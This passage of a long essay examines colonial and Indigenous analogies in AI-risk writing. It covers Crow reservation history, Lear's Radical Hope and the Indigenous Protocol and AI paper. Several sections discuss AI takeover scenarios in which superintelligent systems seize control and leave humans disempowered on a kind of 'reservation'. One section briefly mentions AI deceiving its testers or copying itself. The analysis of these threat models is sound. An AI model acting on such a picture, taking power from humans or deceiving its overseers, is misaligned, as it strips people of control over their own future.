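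The charge does raise a useful question about how writers use the colonial comparison. An essay that likens its readers to the Sioux in 1840 could teach them about the Sioux, or it could only make them feel that they are about to lose something. The second kind of essay may still be right about AI, but it uses the Sioux only to illustrate the readers' own danger.

### Whose world is ending?

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury made a much harsher accusation in a 2020 article in *International Relations* about "white apocalyptic visions" and the futurisms of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. Mitchell is a settler scholar of politics in Canada, and Chaudhury comes from science and technology studies. They argue that many people who write about the end of the world offer plans for rebuilding and improving existing power structures after a catastrophe. In their view, these writers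 want to save a particular world, defined by European standards, and treat people of colour as tools for restoring it or as acceptable losses.

Mitchell and the anthropologist Noah Theriault set out some of the reasoning behind this in *Extinction* (Theriault and Mitchell 2020). They discuss a widely read magazine essay by the journalist David Wallace-Wells, which predicted starvation and perpetual war as the climate warms. They call the genre "apocalypse porn" and ask who exactly is going to die, and who is responsible. Wallace-Wells ends by saying that "we" engineered this doomsday and will surely engineer a way out. Theriault and Mitchell think this "we" almost certainly means modern Western people, who can enjoy the thrill of the world ending from a safe distance and imagine themselves among the few survivors.

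In their view, such stories spread both the blame and the suffering over humanity as a whole. They argue that this hides how Western colonialism and capitalism drive extinction around the world, and that some peoples have already lived through the destruction of their worlds. They cite Kyle Whyte's argument that his people inhabit their ancestors' dystopia. They add that treating mass extinction as humanity's common fate reinforces an old colonial belief that Indigenous peoples are bound to disappear, a belief that Aboriginal Tasmanians have had to fight.

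Mitchell and Chaudhury contrast these visions with Indigenous and Black futurist writing. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an Afrofuturist essay, shows how such work can differ from the stories they criticise. It treats apocalypse as part of family history, describing the author's family and colleagues in the climate justice movement as people who "have grown up out of these shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". Attebery recommends the Anishinaabe writer Gerald Vizenor's idea of "survivance", meaning Native people's active presence and continuing stories, as opposed to bare survival. Higgins likewise observes that many Indigenous writers of speculative fiction reject the politics of victimhood altogether.

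### Robin Hanson's refuge

One text Mitchell and Chaudhury criticise is a chapter by the American economist Robin Hanson in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Hanson considered how to prevent extinction if almost everybody died. A hundred survivors could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so they might have to begin by hunting and gathering. He therefore suggested that it might make sense to stock an underground refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" and their tools. These people would need to be disciplined enough to wait peacefully until it was safe to come out.

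Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that Hanson "quite literally" proposed imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that the idea was to hire skilled foragers and farmers and pay them enough to gain their consent, much as a hiker might hire a guide. Hanson added that he did not care much about their race, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness. A commenter on the post suggested that the critics had misread "disciplined" to mean disciplined by somebody else.

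Hanson is right to reject the accusation of slavery. Nothing in the chapter's proposal calls for force, and so grave a charge needs better evidence than one ambiguous word. His question about whiteness is also fair if whiteness means ancestry, but Mitchell and Chaudhury seem to mean a kind of society, which people of any ancestry could rebuild. That reading makes their claim more coherent, but it doesn't show that the proposed job would be enslavement.

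Still, it is understandable that someone might be suspicious of the proposal. It involves stocking a refuge with people as well as tools, and rotating them from a "well protected region" where they would live simply and keep up their skills. It does not mention what they would be paid, whether they could refuse, or what society they would want to build afterwards. Hanson explained the payment and consent only after the accusation.

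Hanson's reply also doesn't answer a better criticism, Mitchell and Chaudhury's objection to the idea that humanity advances through fixed stages, from hunting to farming to industry. Hanson assumes in his chapter that survivors would mostly have to retrace the path of "our human ancestors", and he values hunter-gatherers because they could start again at the beginning. But the societies of today's foragers have changed since the Stone Age, as all others have, and if foragers were the only survivors, they might see no reason to rebuild industry.

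Hanson's post is the clearest direct answer to Mitchell and Chaudhury's article from anyone who writes about human extinction. Other researchers in the field have discussed related criticisms, but mostly without responding to the article.

### Whiteness and the AI apocalypse

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing in Britain who draws on critical race theory, brings the charge closer to AI in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Ali responds to the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci, who used the name "Apocalyptic AI" for popular books in which robotics and AI researchers promise a paradise on Earth, after which people will upload their minds into machines. Geraci traced these promises to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Ali objects that Geraci almost never mentions race, although European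 Christians had for centuries defined themselves against outsiders, above all Muslims.

For Ali, "the world" means the global order that Europeans began to build after 1492, with the West at its centre and everyone else at the edge. Ali uses "White Crisis" for the anxiety that spreads among white people when others challenge this order. Ali finds it in books from Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) to Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017), and sees the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election as responses to it.

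Ali goes on to argue that when people challenge the line between superior and inferior humans, a new line replaces it. Europeans once distinguished Christians from heathens, and later white people from everyone else. As more people gain recognition as fully human, the old elite can use technology to become more than human and so preserve the gap. Ali calls this "algorithmic racism" because the pattern repeats in new forms, as an algorithm repeats a procedure, although the term usually refers to biased software. On this view, talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy, possibly only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance.

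*Earth beyond repair*, a study of American disaster films, finds a similar anxiety outside the AI literature. The films present a great flood, a nuclear war or a population explosion as a threat to all humanity, which lets them avoid blaming anyone in particular. The study argues that they reverse the real history of who has suffered apocalypses and express a fear of other races taking over the planet.

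Ali's best evidence concerns who speaks for humanity. Ali describes the people behind Apocalyptic AI as mostly white, male and Western, and points to "Earth's Guardians", a 2017 *Wired* article on existential threats whose photograph showed four men and two women, all white Europeans. This is a reasonable complaint about a group that says it wants to protect everyone, but it is weak evidence about why its members are worried, since a group that studied asteroids could also be made up entirely of white Europeans.

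The timing of fears about AI also gives this theory little support. Ali suggests that White Crisis has made the transhumanist project of enhancing humans with technology seem more urgent, while granting that the project has many other causes. But Ali also finds White Crisis literature throughout the past century and traces its roots to the Crusades, so the theory would fit almost any date at which people began to fear AI.

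Ali also groups together people who want different things. Some writers hope that humans will merge with machines or give way to them. Many who warn of an AI takeover are trying to prevent that, and want ordinary humans to stay in charge. A desire to become superhuman cannot easily explain both positions. The worry also exists outside the West. For example, the Chinese outlet Huxiu retold Noah Smith's warning for its readers.

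The general reply to Ali, as to Lempert's charge of projection, is that an argument's origin does not settle its truth. Ali might answer that this misses the point, since the article says the plausibility of Apocalyptic AI should be judged politically, not philosophically, theologically or scientifically. That position goes too far, because whether a system can copy itself to another computer or deceive its testers is partly a technical question, and the answer does not depend on the race of the person who asks it. Motives matter more where evidence is lacking. When a forecaster has to judge how a superintelligence would treat humans, old ideas about superior and inferior peoples can easily take the place of evidence, and Ali gives readers a good reason to watch for them.

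Ali names Indigenous peoples among the outsiders whom Europe defined itself against, but the article focuses mostly on Muslims. Ali also suggests that the more serious threat may be the quiet use of "smart" technologies to enhance some people. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), Ali goes on to sketch a stance of opposition to AI itself.

### Consent and credit

Nobody needs permission to write about the past. If historians had to get consent from the descendants of everyone they mention, most history could not be written, including histories that expose what colonisers did. It would also be hard to say who could give consent, because no organisation speaks for every Aboriginal Tasmanian, let alone all colonised peoples.

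Consent matters more when someone uses a thing that belongs to particular people, such as human remains, sacred songs or stories told in confidence. The museum in Hobart exhibited Truganini's body against her known wishes. An essayist who compares humanity to the Tasmanians uses nothing of that kind, but can still find out what Aboriginal Tasmanians think of the comparison.

It is more reasonable to ask writers to give credit in every case. Chipato and Chandler report the Métis scholar Zoe Todd's complaint about European theorists who present the entanglement of nature and culture as a new discovery, when Indigenous thinkers have taught it for generations. Chipato and Chandler also cite Delf Rothe, who argues that some of this theory values Indigenous knowledge only to the extent that white people can use it to survive. Something similar could happen in writing about AI. The idea that a people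 can survive physically and still lose its world is central to the colonial comparison, but writers who use this idea rarely mention that Indigenous scholars have worked on it for years.

A missing credit doesn't make an argument false, but naming the source lets readers find the rest of what that person thought, which may be inconvenient for the writer who borrowed the idea. Smith's essay does name Charlo, the Salish leader whose line about the coming night it quotes. In the 1876 speech, Charlo protested a plan to tax the Salish and asked why they should pay the white man for what was already theirs. The speech is an argument about property and consent to government as well as a lament. Because that argument concerns the newcomer's right to rule, it also applies to AI, perhaps better than the image of nightfall does.

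### Attention to living people

Theriault and Mitchell ask readers to examine what dire warnings about mass extinction may conceal and what people may do in response, without asking them to disregard the warnings. Their main example is conservation. Some schemes put a price on wildlife and ecosystems, call them "banks" or "insurance policies", and sell credits to offset damage done elsewhere. Theriault and Mitchell say these schemes profit global elites and leave marginalised people in ruined landscapes or fenced-off reserves. In cases like this, the complaint is that the remedy harms living people, which is more serious than a lack of attention.

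The usual reply is that people can worry about both present and future harms, and some evidence supports this in the case of AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

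Survey respondents can say they worry about many problems at once, however, whereas grants, researchers' time and parliamentary debates are limited. A committee that spends an hour on AI takeover can't spend it on land claims, but it might otherwise have spent it on road pricing. To show that writing about extinction diverts attention from Indigenous people in particular, a critic would need evidence that Indigenous people would otherwise have received the attention or the money, and Theriault and Mitchell offer none. Their point about remedies doesn't need such evidence, because a bad scheme does harm regardless of what its designers would otherwise have done.

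Some people who study existential risk share part of this concern. In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Olaf Corry criticise the proposal that governments should treat human survival as a security problem. They point out that the category of "humanity" has historically excluded people whom colonisers called savages and grouped with nature, and that states have used violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. Hobson and Corry fear that emergency powers meant to protect the species could serve a global security elite whose interests are treated as everyone's. They do not conclude that the risks are imaginary.

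Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the field's dominant approach more directly. They say its definition of existential risk, as the loss of very large amounts of future value, rests on ethical assumptions that most people do not share. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) asks how diverse the field is and what the downsides of its work might be. A year later, researchers who had met at a workshop on the subject issued a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, in which they admit that the field still lacks the range of methods and perspectives it needs and commit to changing that. These general criticisms come from inside the field and do not answer Mitchell and Chaudhury or Ali by name.

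Cremer and Kemp's objection is similar to Mitchell and Chaudhury's question about whose world is being saved. Somebody has to decide which of humanity's prospects are worth protecting. If the goal is to maximise future value, then a future in which people lived well on Earth for a million years but never built a vast technological civilisation might count as a catastrophe. People who already live well without wanting such a civilisation could reasonably ask who made that decision for them.

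## The reservation as a picture of human life under AI

AI could take over without killing anyone. In one scenario AI writers often discuss, AIs leave humans a protected place to live, with food, medicine and perhaps local self-government, but make every decision about the wider world themselves. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, treats this as the likely outcome if companies soon build AI that can develop new technology without human help.

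The essay argues that conquerors treated people badly because they wanted something from them, such as labour. A mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to exploit them, and it could keep them comfortable with a tiny fraction of its resources. To do so, it would have to care about them only a little, roughly as much as people would care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Humans could live well, but they would never get back the rest of the reachable universe, which the essay puts at about four billion galaxies.

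People who think AI might spare humanity tend to compare that future to a wildlife reserve or to the position of Native Americans. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that if "selfish humanity" can set land aside for conservation, a superintelligence could do the same for humans. *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem* points out that people build fences instead of killing every large animal, and suggests that an AI could choose "containment without elimination".

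In *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, an Astral Codex Ten essay written when GPT-4 was new, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which AI systems with many different values end up owning most of the economy but find it useful to keep the existing laws. Then "humans might end up like Native Americans in the modern USA", poor and defeated, with little access to power, but protected by the same laws as everyone else and with some self-determination. Kokotajlo, whom Alexander consulted, gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

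Alexander asks why tribes still have land and rights, though he doesn't use the word "reservation", and he gives three reasons. First, enough settlers came to object to killing or robbing Native people. Second, taking what was left wasn't worth the effort. Third, other minorities now have a stake in Native rights, because a government that could cancel those rights might cancel theirs next. He thinks the first reason may not apply to AI, and the second would apply only until the machines were far stronger than people. The third depends on whether any group of AIs would see a threat to humans as a threat to itself.

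The two comparisons are less alike than they seem, because wolves in a national park have no agreement with the park service that could be broken. Most of the older reservations in the United States began with treaties, in which a Native nation gave up some of its land and kept the rest. The history of the Crow, in Montana, shows how much that difference matters, although philosophers know it mainly as a story about loss.

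### "After this nothing happened"

The Crow, who call themselves Apsáalooke, hunted buffalo on the northern Plains and fought the Sioux and other neighbours for the hunting grounds. By the mid-1880s the herds were gone and the Crow were living on a reservation. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but would say almost nothing about the years after the buffalo. He explained that when the buffalo went away "the hearts of my people fell to the ground," that his people could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

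In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear asked what those words would mean if they were true. He thought they might describe something about the world as well as a mood. The easy interpretation, mentioned in a tribute to Lear on the blog The New Yorker and Me, is that Plenty Coups was depressed or was describing his people's depression.

His argument starts from counting coups, the Crow system for recognising brave acts in war. A warrior could earn a coup, for example, by striking an armed enemy with a stick or taking a horse tied up inside an enemy camp. These acts were brave only within a way of life in which tribes fought and raided each other. On the reservation, where the United States had banned such warfare, a young man who took a Sioux horse was a thief, and the police would deal with him. Nothing he did could count as a coup, so he could not even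 fail to count one. Similarly, if everyone had forgotten football, a player who kicked a ball between two posts would not score, however well he kicked it.

Lear thought the damage spread far beyond war, because hunting and fighting gave a purpose to most other activities, including cooking a meal or raising a child. If an event is something that matters within a way of life, then no events happen once that way of life has ended, even if people remain active. *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* distinguishes this from ordinary defeat. Athens temporarily lost its democracy after Sparta defeated it, and the American South lost some of its most cherished practices in the Civil War, but neither suffered a complete loss of meaning.

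Plenty Coups still believed there was something to live for. As a boy he had dreamed that the buffalo disappeared, and that a storm blew down every tree in a forest except the one where a chickadee lived. Crow elders took the dream to mean that white people would overrun the Plains, and that the Crow should survive as the chickadee did, by listening and learning from others. Lear calls this response radical hope, a hope for revival "in a form that is not yet intelligible" (quoted in *Radical Hope*, Metapsychology's review of his book). A person with this hope trusts that a good life will be possible again without yet having the concepts to describe it.

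### From the Crow to AI

*On Preservation*, an essay in the magazine The Point, applies Lear's argument to AI. It argues that most critics of AI wrongly focus on jobs, electricity and inequality, when AI might destroy the concepts people need to discuss such things at all. It warns that people may one day say of our own society that nothing happened.

Their main example is merit, which they compare to counting coups because it helps a society decide what deserves honour. People argue constantly about who has merit and how far it should be rewarded, but a machine that lets anyone pass off its work as their own could make the word itself meaningless. Insisting on doing one's own work could become a hobby, like using a typewriter. They make a similar point about love letters. If all that matters is whether the letter works, it is hard to explain why the person who signs it should have written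 it.

Chess is a fair test of this claim and counts somewhat against it. Computers have played better than the best humans since the late 1990s, yet people still admire grandmasters and have become stricter about cheating. But chess has referees and bans outside help. The worry is stronger for job applications and love letters, which no one referees.

*On Preservation* is about people using AI tools, and the loss it describes could happen while humans remained fully in charge. It is a useful addition to the takeover scenario because a plan that kept people safe and well fed might still leave them with little to do that they could take pride in. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues also use a Native comparison, but to describe a milder possibility. They say Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with modern tools that allow more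 elaborate traditional art and with stronger ties between tribes, but are relatively marginal within modern states. Human culture could likewise flourish while machines made most of what people read and watched.

These two accounts can hardly both be right about Native cultures. The Point's writers refer to "the end of their culture" when discussing the Crow, and contrast this tragedy with a worse one, in which technology companies treat humanity as the primitive tribe. In *A Different Kind of Courage* (2007), a review of Lear's book, the philosopher Charles Taylor was blunter: "Many of the Crow people survive; but their culture is gone." Crow people have written a good deal about the years in which nothing is supposed to have happened, and their accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that their culture ended.

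### Crow accounts of the reservation years

Plenty Coups himself farmed, kept a store and went to Washington many times to defend Crow land. The Point mentions that he testified before Congress, which he did because Montana's senators had backed bills from about 1910 to open the reservation to homesteaders. Plenty Coups and other chiefs fought the bills with the help of younger men who had been to school, among them Robert Yellowtail. In 1919 Yellowtail reminded a Senate committee that President Wilson had promised self-determination to small nations, and argued that the Crow were such a nation. The following year Congress divided most of the remaining land among Crow families instead of giving it to settlers.

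This was a partial success. In 1851 the United States recognised some 38 million acres as Crow territory, and the treaty of 1868 left about 8 million. The reservation covers around 2.3 million acres, or 6% of the 1851 area. Many of the families who received land in 1920 later sold or leased it to white ranchers. The Crow had fought beside the US Army against the Sioux in 1876, so being an ally gave them only limited protection.

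Yellowtail became superintendent of the reservation in 1934, the first Crow to head the agency that had governed his people. He brought buffalo back to the Bighorn Mountains, where the tribe keeps a herd today. In 1941 William Big Day revived the Sun Dance, which the Crow had given up in the 1870s, using a form he had learned from the Shoshone. Before the reservation, the Crow had danced it mainly to gain help in taking revenge on an enemy, and Lear asks what the dance could mean once there was nobody to fight. The Crow who took up the revived dance did so for other reasons, such as healing.

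The evidence hardest to reconcile with Lear's argument is the war record of Joseph Medicine Crow, a Crow historian who died in 2016 at 102. To become a war chief, a Crow man had to touch an enemy in battle, take an enemy's weapon, lead a successful war party and steal an enemy's horse. Medicine Crow did all four as an American soldier in Germany. He knocked down a German soldier and took his rifle, led a party through fire to fetch explosives, and drove off about fifty horses belonging to SS officers, singing a Crow song as he rode away. When he described this at home, the elders told him he had qualified as a war chief.

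On Lear's account, counting coups had stopped making sense sixty years earlier, yet Crow elders in the 1940s still knew the rules well enough to apply them to a war in Europe. Lear could answer that this is an example of radical hope succeeding, since no one in 1884 could have imagined it. That answer is reasonable, but it requires him to give up the idea that the old concept was dead. It also works better for Lear than for Taylor, because if Crow culture had disappeared, nobody could have told Medicine Crow that his actions counted as coups.

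Women's lives also complicate this picture. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who also spoke to Linderman, supports Lear when she says, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand." But in a memoir of their household, Alma Hogan Snell, the granddaughter she raised, describes Pretty Shield teaching her to find and use wild plants, telling her stories and praying with her. Pretty Shield clearly felt lost at times, but she still passed on much of what she knew.

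A simpler objection to Lear's reading is that Plenty Coups may just have been declining to describe a miserable period to someone who had watched it. According to Linderman, he went on to say that Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did, and added, "You saw what happened to us when the buffalo went away." Linderman was also collecting stories of the old days, and he worked through an interpreter and sign language, so a large theory rests on a few translated words. Lear was open about this. He asked what the words could mean and didn't claim to have discovered what Plenty Coups had in mind. Writers who repeat his conclusion as a fact about the Crow leave out that caution.

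Lear got to know Crow people well. In 2020 the Chicago research institute he directed helped present the exhibition *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors*. The Crow curator Nina Sanders chose historic shields and beadwork for it, along with new work by Crow artists.

### Self-government today

The Crow have about 14,000 enrolled members, most of whom live on or near the reservation. They turned down the constitution that the federal government offered tribes in the 1930s and wrote their own in 1948, then replaced it in 2001 with one that set up a legislature and courts. The tribe has its own college. A few thousand people speak Crow, which is a lot for a Native language in the United States, but far fewer children learn it at home than fifty years ago.

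Crow people have also used American law to regain rights. In the 1980s Janine Pease, the founding president of the college, and other Native voters sued Big Horn County, and a federal court ruled that its method of electing commissioners unlawfully weakened their vote. In 2014 Clayvin Herrera followed some elk off the reservation into a national forest in Wyoming and shot one, and the state convicted him of hunting out of season. The Crow government supported him in the Supreme Court, which held in 2019 that Wyoming's admission as a state had not ended the hunting right in the 1868 treaty.

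They have also lost important cases. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the bed of the Bighorn River, which runs through the reservation, belonged to Montana. It also ruled that the tribe had no general power to regulate hunting and fishing by non-members on land that non-members owned, which was then about 28% of the reservation.

### Reservations as homelands

Officials often meant reservations to confine people, but many tribal nations call theirs homelands, for legal as well as sentimental reasons. Under American law, a tribe that signed a reservation treaty was keeping land it already owned rather than being given it. The tribe sold or surrendered some of its land and reserved the rest, which is where the word comes from. In a speech that a fur trader reported in the 1830s, the Crow chief Arapooish said the Great Spirit had put the Crow country "exactly in the right place", and the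 Crow reservation is part of that country.

The Muscogee (Creek) Nation's reservation in Oklahoma is different because the United States forced the Muscogee out of Georgia and Alabama in the 1830s, along what became known as the Trail of Tears. Congressional Digest's *Opinion of the Court In McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) quotes the 1832 treaty, in which the Muscogee gave up "all their land, East of the Mississippi River". In exchange, the government guaranteed them a new country in the West. Around 1900 Congress divided this country into private plots, many of which passed to settlers. Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and for more than a century acted as if the reservation no longer existed.

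The question reached the Supreme Court through the case of Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of sexual offences against a child. Under a federal law, states generally can't try Native people for serious crimes committed on a reservation, so McGirt argued that Oklahoma had had no right to try him. The court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2020) wrote in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that only Congress can end a reservation, and that it has to say so clearly, which it had never done. The opinion begins, "On the far end of the Trail of Tears was a promise." The reservation includes most of the city of Tulsa (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides McGirt v. Oklahoma*, 2020).

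The ruling did not free McGirt, who was serving a 500-year sentence. Yes! Magazine's *Indian Country Treaties Are Valid—and Matter, Says Supreme Court Ruling* (2020) explains that a federal court could try him again. The ruling also did not transfer anyone's house to the Muscogee, since a reservation is an area of jurisdiction and people of any ancestry can own land inside it. Chief Justice Roberts, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, warned in dissent that decades of convictions could be thrown out. Oklahoma's highest criminal court largely prevented this the next year by refusing to reopen final cases.

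The Muscogee chief, David Hill, told reporters, "It's never too late to make things right." Oklahoma courts soon applied the same reasoning to the reservations of the Choctaw and several other nations, and nearly half the state is now Indian country under criminal law. Choctaw Nation's *McGirt vs Oklahoma* calls the opinion narrow and focused but "one for the ages". Jace Weaver, in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, calls it arguably the most important decision in federal Indian law since the late 1980s. But in 2022 the Supreme Court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on these reservations, despite opposition from tribal governments.

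McGirt also shows how fragile the protection is. The Muscogee won because Congress had not ended their reservation, and the court accepted that Congress could end it whenever it chose.

### Poverty and broken promises

Life on reservations is still hard. The National Center for Health Statistics put the life expectancy of American Indians and Alaska Natives at 70.1 years in 2023, more than eight years below the national figure. According to the Census Bureau, about 21% of them lived in poverty that year, compared with 11% of all Americans. Most of the people counted in these figures live outside reservations, and poverty on reservations is generally worse. On the Crow reservation, researchers working with residents have found bacteria or unsafe levels of metals such as uranium in many household wells.

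The history of reservations bears on the claim that a superintelligence would keep humans in comfort because doing so would take few of its resources. In the 1868 treaty the United States promised the Crow a doctor and a teacher. Decent health care on every reservation would take up a small part of the federal budget, yet the US Commission on Civil Rights concluded in 2018 that Congress had underfunded it for decades. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a related objection, citing Indigenous peoples and extinct species as examples of what humans did not care enough to protect. An AI might give up no more by leaving the Earth its small share of sunlight than a billionaire would by giving away a few dollars, but billionaires do not give a few dollars to everyone who wants them.

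Another commenter answered that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would keep humanity alive. That may be true, but survival is a much lower standard than the comfort the essay expects, and the United States has met only the lower standard for people on reservations.

### How well the comparison fits

The reservation is a good picture of lost control. The Crow could not keep the buffalo, stop the United States from taking most of their country or make it pay for what it had promised, and Congress can still change the terms without their agreement. The testimony of Plenty Coups and Pretty Shield suggests that the reservation is also a fair picture of lost meaning, if that loss is understood as severe but incomplete.

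However, both "preserved" and "powerless" are misleading descriptions of the Crow. For much of the reservation period, the United States was trying to dissolve Native nations by dividing up their land and sending their children to boarding schools to unlearn their languages. To the extent that the Crow were preserved as a people, they did it themselves. They could do this because they kept some collective agency even at their weakest, and used it to win more. The reservation is therefore a worse image than a zoo for people who are kept alive but can do nothing for themselves.

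Humans under AI might not have the same opportunities. Like the Aboriginal campaigners in Australia, the Crow had something that others needed, first as army scouts and later as voters, and they could turn to a court that sometimes ruled against its own government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states now depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and labour, but that AI could supply all three. AI could also take over much of the work of drafting and interpreting the law. Even if humans then held a treaty as clear as the one the Muscogee signed in 1832, only the other party's machines might be there to rule on what it meant.

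## The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence position paper

Some Indigenous scholars and artists have asked whether people could have something like a treaty with AI systems, and what each side would owe the other. Their best-known answer, *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), began as an entry in an essay competition. The competition invited replies to a 2017 manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, against the belief that computers will eventually be able to simulate the whole messy world. Lewis, Arista and colleagues agreed with much of the manifesto but objected that Ito, who had praised engineers' guidelines for designing AI around human well-being, still put humans at the centre. They wanted to widen the "circle of relationships" to include machines, from robot dogs to any strong AI that may arrive later.

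*Making Kin with the Machines* changes the roles in the colonial comparison. In its account, AI might itself be colonised, and the developers resemble the colonisers.

### Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota relations

The authors wrote three separate accounts because they do not believe there is a single Indigenous philosophy. Noelani Arista, a Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian) historian, starts from the story of Hāloa, the stillborn son of the sky father Wākea and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani. Kalo, or taro, the staple food of Hawaiians, grew from his buried body. A second son was also named Hāloa. People look after the plant and the plant feeds them, so each has an obligation to the other. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when poi, a paste made from kalo, is on the table.

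Arista suggests thinking of AI as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the land that nourishes people. The test of a good relationship is whether it is *pono*, meaning balanced and good for everyone in it. She also asks who gains *mana* (power or prestige) from AI. She writes that people currently imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to its developers' wealth and mana, which upsets relations among humans and between humans and machines.

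Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree performance artist, begins with the grammar of his language, which classes things as animate or inanimate without ranking one above the other. A record player is animate but a record is not, and some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Everything in both categories has a place in *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship. Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, whether that circle could include AI. Goulet immediately considered how one would address it, and said a younger AI would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister". Asked whether he would personally accept an AI as kin, Goulet said yes, with a proviso, and pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

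The artist Suzanne Kite, who is Oglala Lakota, wrote the Lakota account. In the cosmology she describes, spirits come from elsewhere, and humans can call on them or even bribe them but cannot make them. So an inventor can't give a machine a spirit the way inventors do in films, though the machine might already contain one. Kite's grandfather, Standing Cloud, teaches that stones are ancestors who speak and want to help. Computers are made of mined stone and metal, so for Kite a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines. She also describes the *huŋká* ceremony, which makes people relatives. Whoever asks for it should be ready to give away everything they own.

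Kite says it is irrelevant whether a machine is intelligent enough to deserve a relationship, but for Goulet, a machine's likeness to a human seems to affect how he would treat it, though not whether he would accept it.

### The warning against slavery

All four authors warn against treating AI as a slave. Scientists and preachers declared Indigenous people non-human, and slaveholders found elaborate justifications for owning people. The authors conclude that societies with this history should not trust their own judgement about who counts. They also argue that a habit of treating human-like beings as slaves "debases every human relation it touches", including those of the supposed master. Kite adds that if a way of thinking allows people to enslave even one object, nothing is safe from enslavement.

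The argument about the owners is the strongest, because it works even if machines feel nothing. Kant similarly argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. The historical argument is a good reason for caution, but it can't show that AI systems have interests. Enslaved people could testify to their suffering, and their owners ignored them, whereas a language model trained on human writing might describe suffering whether or not it felt any. Kite's argument seems too sweeping, at least to anyone who does not share her starting point, since most people who own tools have never wanted to own a person. She might reply that the careless use of things is what ruined the land around the mines.

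### The Honolulu workshops

The authors wanted to bring more people into the conversation, and in 2019 Lewis and several others organised two workshops on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu. Lewis, who teaches computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, is Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan. The University of Oregon's *Indigenous Protocol and AI* gives the nations of the other organisers, who, besides Arista and Kite, were Angie Abdilla (Trawlwoolway, from Tasmania), the neuroscientist ʻŌiwi Parker Jones (Kanaka Maoli) and Michelle Lee Brown (Euskaldun, or Basque).

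Thirty-five people accepted invitations. Most were Indigenous, from communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. They included engineers, artists, linguists and language keepers. Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media took part. The first workshop, in March, opened with an *ʻawa* ceremony to welcome the visitors to Hawaiian territory and remind them of their obligations. A smaller group returned in late May and spent about a week writing and building.

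The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), by the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, runs to about 200 pages and has fourteen contributions, including essays, poems, design guidelines and reports on software. It describes its format as deliberately "multivocal and unruly". It argues that Indigenous knowledge grows out of particular territories, so no single Indigenous perspective exists, and that scholars did real damage by blending many peoples' practices into one. No contributor claims to speak even for their own community.

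This makes the paper hard to cite as a position, despite its title. A government official who wants to know what Indigenous peoples think about AI will not find an answer in it, and the authors would say that the official should ask the people concerned.

The paper uses *protocol* to mean a community's guidelines for beginning, keeping and changing relationships with people, animals, rocks and wind. A protocol may govern a formal ceremony or how a grandchild behaves towards a grandparent. Engineers use the same word for the rules that let computers exchange data, and the authors like the overlap. Computer protocols also contain assumptions about proper behaviour, such as what counts as a successful exchange. In the authors' view, developers are starting a relationship that they will have to look after, though they may think they are making a product.

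One of the workshops' five themes was AI as *skabe*, from an Anishinaabe word for an unobtrusive helper at ceremonies whom the community respects. The working group presents this as a middle way between *Blade Runner*, in which the machine is a slave, and *Terminator*, in which it is a tyrant. The people such an AI helps would owe it something in return.

### The seven guidelines

The paper's design guidelines are the closest thing it has to a summary. The authors labeled them "v.1" because they expected communities to rewrite them, and did not rank them by importance. The examples below come from elsewhere in the paper.

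1. Locality. Developers should design a system with a particular community, so that it helps to care for that place. The makers of a language app called Hua Kiʻi wanted it to detect where a user was and offer the Indigenous language of that area.
2. Relationality and reciprocity. Designs should reflect how humans and non-humans depend on each other, and each community decides what place AI has among its relations. Brown designed a virtual eel elder that teaches sayings in Basque, but only at the right season and phase of the moon. A player who leaves without the proper farewell may have to rebuild the relationship before learning more.
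3. Responsibility, relevance and accountability. A system should answer first to the community it serves. Ashley Cordes, a Coquille scholar, proposes combining AI with blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter, to help her tribe manage its own business.
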